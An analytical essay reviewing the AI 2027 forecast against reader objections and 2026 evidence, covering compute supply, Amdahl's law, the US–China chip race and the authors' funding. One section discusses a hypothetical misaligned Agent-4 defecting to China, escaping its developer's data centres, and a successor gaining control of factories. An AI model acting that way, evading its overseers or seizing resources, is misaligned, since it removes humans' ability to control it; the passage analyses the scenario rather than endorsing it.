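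The result depends on how precisely the chip does its arithmetic. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, put an H100 at 10^15 operations a second using 16-bit numbers, so each copy would need about a third of a chip. Less precise arithmetic is faster and reduces that to closer to a tenth. Counting operations also leaves out the time a chip spends fetching parameters from memory, and Dean used memory speed instead to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run.

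Kokotajlo and Lifland nevertheless reached nearly the same number as the commenter. They assumed OpenBrain would have the equivalent of 10 million H100s in 2027 and would use 5% of them to run 200,000 copies at 400 tokens a second each. That is 160 tokens a second per chip, or just under a tenth of a chip for each copy working at human speed. At the commenter's figure of a tenth of a chip per copy, the same 500,000 chips could run 5 million human-speed copies.

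By this estimate, a shortage of chips for running the AI looks unlikely. Even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 500,000 copies. But the estimate assumes that a model of this size can do a human researcher's work, and the commenter admitted that superintelligence might need up to a thousand times as much computing power. That would leave 5,000 copies, about the staff of one large company.

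It also leaves out the experiments. Dean expected the leading company to use about 35% of its computing power for them, which for OpenBrain would be 3.5 million chips. OpenBrain's AI copies do as much coding as 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed. There would be just over two chips for each of those 1.5 million to run experiments on.

zurfer doubted that a company would put most of its computing power into research at all. If it turned customers away, a rival would serve them and have more money for research. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the authors answered a similar argument by saying that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for the year or so that a takeoff would last. That only works if the takeoff is as short as they expect.

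Others thought there would not be enough chips or electricity. siliconc0w wrote that nobody could build enough power by 2027, and another commenter pointed to reports that Microsoft and Google were cutting their spending on data centres. The world's computing power nevertheless tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Dean had expected it to roughly double, though from a higher starting point, reaching the equivalent of 18 million H100s and 15 gigawatts of demand by the end of that year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported totals of more than 15 million and more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026.

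Hardware was a little behind the forecast but growing faster than expected. Reaching Dean's forecast of 40 million chips by the end of 2026 would require about 2.7-fold growth from the January figure. His forecast for 2027 is 100 million chips and 62 gigawatts, so siliconc0w could still be right. Even then, a shortage of electricity would matter more before the takeoff than during it, because Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that computing power for training would not increase once the takeoff began.

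### Amdahl's law

The most careful version of the bottleneck argument came from outside the thread. Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, based it on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job goes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job goes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Speeding up 90% of the work 100-fold therefore makes the whole job only about 9 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the whole job would go only 10 times faster.

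A multiplier of 2,000 is possible only if the parts that AI cannot speed up take less than 0.05% of the original time, or about four hours out of a year. Newman thought some parts were bound to be hard to speed up. Besides writing code, AI companies collect and clean data, design tests, supervise training runs and check for safety, and future models might need help from experts in fields such as law.

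Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this. They argued that even if coding experiments took half of researchers' time and AI did not speed it up, research could still go more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments, because fewer would be wasted. Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors when it depends on many. He added that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which he expected AI to acquire late.

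Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded with a thought experiment in which the 1,000 best mathematicians are each copied a billion times and run at 1,000 times normal speed. He argued that pure mathematics would surely advance more than 1,000 times faster, however many different tasks it involves, because the copies can do all of them. In his view, the same holds for the superhuman AI researcher, which by definition is at least as good as the best humans at the whole job. Greenblatt thought the serious limit was computing power for experiments, and that Newman had hardly discussed it. The authors endorsed this reply, although Greenblatt also thought their multipliers were too high.

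Newman largely accepted Greenblatt's reply. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), he withdrew the original form of his objection because he had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title. But he pointed out that the milestone might take longer to reach under the broader definition. An AI that can do everything involved in making better AI is already close to being able to do any mental work, and the company has to build it without its help. Greenblatt's reply therefore moves the difficulty to an earlier stage but doesn't remove it.

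The remaining question was how far good judgement can reduce the need for experiments. Greenblatt guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets ten times as much out of the same computing power as a typical employee. An AI that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap would get 10 × 10, or 100, times as much out of it as the best employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends and put the gap between typical and best at 3.25 times. They squared that to get about 10, which raised their multiplier from 25 to 250. Both calculations assume that the advantage keeps growing at the same rate beyond the best humans, which nobody has been able to test.

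A commenter on Newman's second post argued that a company with a few hundred mediocre researchers who thought 100 times more slowly would clearly fall far behind, so a company with many excellent, very fast researchers ought to pull far ahead. But under Amdahl's law, slowing down one part of a process can change the total time far more than speeding it up. If research is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, thinking 100 times more slowly makes research about 50 times slower, while thinking 100 times faster makes it only about twice as fast. To pull far ahead, the better researchers would also have to shorten the waiting.

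### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

Google DeepMind's experience supported them. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. It said about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment.

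The October report does not test the full takeoff, which begins only when AI can do all the coding. It is evidence against the stage before, in which OpenBrain's algorithms were improving 50% faster by early 2026. But by the scenario's arithmetic, that would make overall progress only 25% faster, which might not stand out in an index. The following month, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

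The best evidence so far against PollardsRho's expectation of ever smaller gains is data from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The data do not show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from human researchers with more chips.

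Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supported another part of the scenario's case. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some among the best in the world. In AI 2027, the leading company builds data centres for training runs a hundred times that size. If algorithms matter this much, a takeoff could happen without bigger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, the bottleneck that Greenblatt thought Newman should have argued about.

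## The US–China race and the authors' motives

If a shortage of chips limits how fast AI improves, the country with the most chips has a large advantage. In AI 2027 that country is the United States, and China keeps up partly by stealing an American model. Some commenters in Tenoke's thread thought this part of the story was political, and others asked what its authors stood to gain.

### Whether the story was unfair to China

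porphyra called the scenario "very sinophobic". DeepSeek's models and the AI agent Manus had shown that China could innovate, porphyra wrote, but the story made it sound as if China would keep falling behind unless it stole. hexator also found it far too dismissive of China. Sugimot0 compared it to McCarthyism and objected to the "legions" of Communist Party spies inside OpenBrain, a word that AI 2027 does use.

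MugaSofer replied that AI 2027 attributes the lag to American chip controls. DeepCent does very impressive work with too little computing power, and MugaSofer thought this was based directly on DeepSeek, whose R1 model was impressive but several months behind OpenAI. aoanevdus suggested thinking about the intended readers, because people who worry about AI safety often have to argue with Americans who want to go faster to beat China. AI 2027 accepts that the United States has to compete, then shows how slowing down to make AI safe could help it win. aoanevdus thought people in China could make the same case to their own government.

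Alexander later made a similar argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from a tenfold American lead in computing power and estimated that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. Losing 2% of its computing power would leave the United States with 9.8 times as much as China.

MugaSofer's reply addresses the lag but not the spying. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a spring 2025 response to critics, says that companies in both countries constantly steal one another's methods, often just by hiring researchers away or reading published papers. In the scenario, China commits the major theft, so porphyra had some reason to complain.

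princealiiiii doubted that stolen weights would be much use in the long run, because the lasting value is in the training methods and data. That would be true of an ordinary chatbot. In the scenario, though, the stolen model does AI research, and even the earlier Agent-1 would have sped up China's research by nearly 50%.

### Chips and talent

clayhacks had a more practical objection. The story assumed that China would never really catch up with American chip companies, although it was investing heavily in chips and was much more willing to use industrial policy. clayhacks thought the lag could shrink or even reverse.

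The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. But the American chips are divided among several companies, while in the forecast China pools two-thirds of its chips in one project. That project has 10% of the world's total, and the leading American company has 15–20%. The fivefold national lead shrinks to 1.5 to 2 times between the top projects, which is why the authors expected China to be just three to six months behind.

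The authors did not expect Chinese chip factories to catch up by 2027. Huawei's best chips depended on silicon wafers from Taiwan's TSMC, and China's SMIC was well behind. Catching up would require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make. The authors thought China might mass-produce its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforced its export controls strictly.

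They also conceded that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff did not happen until the 2030s. With weak enforcement, they expected America's lead to fall to almost nothing by 2030, Lifland's median year for the superhuman coder when the scenario came out. By that forecast, clayhacks could easily have been right. The group has more recently moved its forecast towards 2027, which weakens the objection.

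Other critics thought China's larger supply of researchers might make up for its lack of chips. The authors answered that America attracts talent from all over the world, and that extra researchers would still have to wait for computing power. In their takeoff forecast, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, made progress only 25 times faster. By comparison, they wrote, a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage "barely even registers".

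By their own figures, it might matter more than that. If every doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same factor, and a thousandfold increase speeds it up 25-fold, then four times as many researchers would make research about 1.9 times as fast. The real figure would be lower because some of the 25-fold gain comes from having better researchers. But even half that gain would be significant against a compute lead of 1.5 to 2 times.

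### What China did in 2026

In AI 2027, nationalisation gives the DeepCent group almost half of China's AI computing power and more than 80% of the country's new chips by mid-2026.

In reality, China does not appear to have pooled its chips like this. Alibaba still competes with other Chinese chatbot makers, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*, and the government has focused on getting people to use AI. It has told state-owned enterprises to adopt the technology and wants it in 70% of key industrial sectors by 2027. According to a May 2026 JPMorganChase report, the United States is betting on the most capable models and China on widespread use, especially in manufacturing. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* put the American share of AI computing power at about 70% and the Chinese share at 10%, and noted that China's spending was spread across many companies.

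Even so, in December 2026 the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best public American ones. AI 2027 put the gap at about six months in mid-2026, which was roughly right. But it expected China to stay that close by pooling its chips, and China has done so without pooling them. This gives some support to porphyra's view of Chinese research, although leaked methods may have helped, and American companies have stronger models they have not released.

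The latest American chip rule supports MugaSofer's side. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026) explains that since 19 November, advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have required a licence. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If Moonshot is right, computing power matters about as much as the authors thought.

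### Whether a misaligned AI would side with China

One commenter thought AI 2027 had chosen the wrong winner. The commenter described a misaligned Agent-4 as "a brain in a jar looking for a body" and argued that it would want factories and power stations, which China can build faster than the United States. The AI would therefore defect to China, give it the designs for advanced chipmaking machines and protect Taiwan's chip factories from a Chinese attack.

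The authors accepted that China has a big advantage in energy, but thought it would matter little before the 2030s because chips would run out first. Chips are also a problem for the defection theory, because Agent-4 runs on American ones and China would need years to turn designs into working factories. Agent-4 would also have to get out of OpenBrain's data centres. Kokotajlo, answering a different critic in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, called an escape attempt "a super risky strategy". In the race ending, Agent-4's successor doesn't need to escape, since the American government trusts it with factories.

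### One company in the lead

zurfer found it implausible that one company would keep increasing its lead. In the two years before the scenario, leading models had become closer in ability, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had taken turns at the front. er4hn raised a related point in the smaller Hacker News thread of June 2025. Nationalisation explained why China had only one lab, but er4hn could not see why OpenBrain did not split into competing labs, as had already happened in real life. Max Harms also objected to putting everything into one company in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and expected fiercer competition and a more impressive China.

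The authors replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that in a fast takeoff a lead of a few months would become a large gap in ability. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in one month. A rival two months behind on the same path would not yet have the superintelligent AI researcher when OpenBrain reached superintelligence.

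AI 2027 put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that the lead among the top American companies was more like zero to two months. One reader doubted that any company led overall, because different companies were ahead in different areas. The newest models fit that description. In November, Hong found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index, but Fable averaged 17 points more on Epoch's own work.

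zurfer has been right so far. The authors' reply is about a takeoff that has not begun, so these results do not refute it, but a closer race would change the story. OpenBrain's committee worries about a Chinese project two months behind. If two or three American companies were just as close, OpenBrain could not buy much time by slowing down alone.

### A rational White House

ks2048's objection was that the White House of 2027 would not react sanely to events. The story's president does at least follow an orderly process. A staff member sets out the options, from doing nothing to nationalising OpenBrain, and the president listens to advisers from the technology industry and settles for stricter security requirements. These come too late to stop China stealing Agent-2, so the process is more orderly than successful.

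Harms also thought it was a mistake to expect sane, predictable AI policy from the Trump administration. The authors accepted that its policies varied wildly in quality, but pointed to its recent decision to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China as evidence that it sometimes took good advice. They were less worried about tariffs, which the technology writer Azeem Azhar thought could make an advanced data centre 15–17% more expensive. The computing power behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 17% shortfall takes only about six weeks to make up.

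Donald Trump's statements about AI in autumn 2026 were not very consistent. The Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026) reported that he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity. Three weeks later he created an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

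ks2048 had a point about how tidy the story was. But a president who resists regulating American companies while restricting China's access to chips is not far from the one in AI 2027.

### "If we don't do it, someone else will"

amelius used this sentence to explain why AI companies would carry on whatever the danger. achierius called it obviously untrue. Google and others had been holding back their research because they thought the world was not ready, investors were not yet pouring in money, and China was not especially interested in this kind of AI. Then people at OpenAI, and later Anthropic, decided that they "had no choice".

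pixl97 answered that somebody would eventually do it unless regulation stopped them, since computers were getting faster anyway, and that the American companies had brought the date forward by only a year or two. achierius thought any delay was worth having when millions or billions of lives might be at stake. On this point they were closer than they sounded. A year or two is a long time in a scenario where the whole takeoff lasts less than a year.

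The history is less one-sided than achierius suggested. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the plan China's government published in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But American technology companies soon began using the threat of China to argue against regulation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) still called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead. The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* warned that racing can create the race it was meant to answer, and asked what the winner would do next if its rival was only a year or two behind.

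achierius cited human cloning and Antarctica as evidence that countries can hold back, and HeatrayEnjoyer added bioweapons and ever larger nuclear stockpiles. Cloning is a weak comparison because a country that bans it gives up little money or power. Bioweapons are a closer one, since a country might gain by cheating. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing the 1972 convention against bioweapons, which has no inspectors. Nuclear treaties worked better because each side could count the other's missiles, but both sides kept their weapons.

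HeatrayEnjoyer argued that AI would be easier to control than any of these because "GPUs can't be dug out of the ground". This is the strongest part of the case for restraint. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so chips would be much easier to track under a treaty than ideas. But smugglers have already brought many of these chips into China, and better algorithms are reducing the number needed to train a powerful model.

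Some governments are talking about restraint. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that includes human oversight and independent checks. This is still only a proposal, and it would do little about the race unless the US and China both accepted it.

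### Who wrote the scenario and who paid

superconduct123 asked why the biggest AI predictions always came from people who neither built the technology nor used it every day. Tenoke pointed out that the first author listed had worked at OpenAI. That is only a partial answer, because Kokotajlo was a governance researcher there and worked on scenario planning, according to the AI Futures Project.

Some of the others had more technical backgrounds. *AI 2027* lists Lifland's research on making AI systems robust, Larsen's work on AI safety and Dean's computer science degree. Alexander is a psychiatrist, and he stressed in *Open Thread 412* that the project does not employ him. Lifland also ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Bjorkbat objected that so-called superforecasters are no better than anyone else beyond about two years, but *AI 2027* has the superhuman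 coder arriving in March 2027, just within that limit.

Other commenters suspected a sales pitch, though they disagreed about what the authors were selling. torginus saw the scenario as another appeal for AI regulation that played on people's fears. heavyset_go called it "simply great marketing" for AI companies, and resource0x claimed that such articles appeared whenever Nvidia, Google or Microsoft shares fell. The last charge is hard to believe, because the project involved about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. stego-tech explained the story's popularity better, saying that safety advocates, AI enthusiasts and people who wanted to mock it could all use it.

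torginus was right that the authors wanted to influence policy. AI 2027 describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation", but a fundraising page by the AI Futures Project (2025) promised meetings with policymakers and a policy "playbook" for the American government. In *Why America Wins* the authors urged Washington to put chip controls ahead of even national defence, although they would have preferred an agreement with China to a race. The group's later *AI 2040* sets out what it thinks should happen.

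One commenter wondered who paid the authors, and another guessed that AI companies did. In September 2025 the group disclosed a grant of $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. It received this money after the scenario came out, so the figures do not show who paid for the writing. Its website also mentions an unnamed major individual donor. None of the funders it names is an AI company, but Jonas Vollmer, the group's chief operating officer, also helps manage an AI venture fund, which AlphaAndOmega0 said had invested early in Anthropic.

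Kokotajlo's conduct does not suggest that he was promoting OpenAI. When he left OpenAI, he called for AI companies to be more open. Neel Nanda, who donated to the project, described him as a whistleblower who "tried to walk away from large amounts of money".

The authors' motives are a reason to check the forecast's figures carefully, but they don't settle whether it is right. Someone trying to promote AI companies would be likely to exaggerate their success, and AI 2027 did forecast that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion about four months earlier than it did. But it also forecast annualised revenue of $18 billion for the end of 2025, and the real figure was about $20 billion. One commenter pointed out that the sceptics had interests too, because many people on Hacker News had a financial reason to deny that AI threatened their jobs. Even so, ahofmann's complaints about AI-written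 code could be true.
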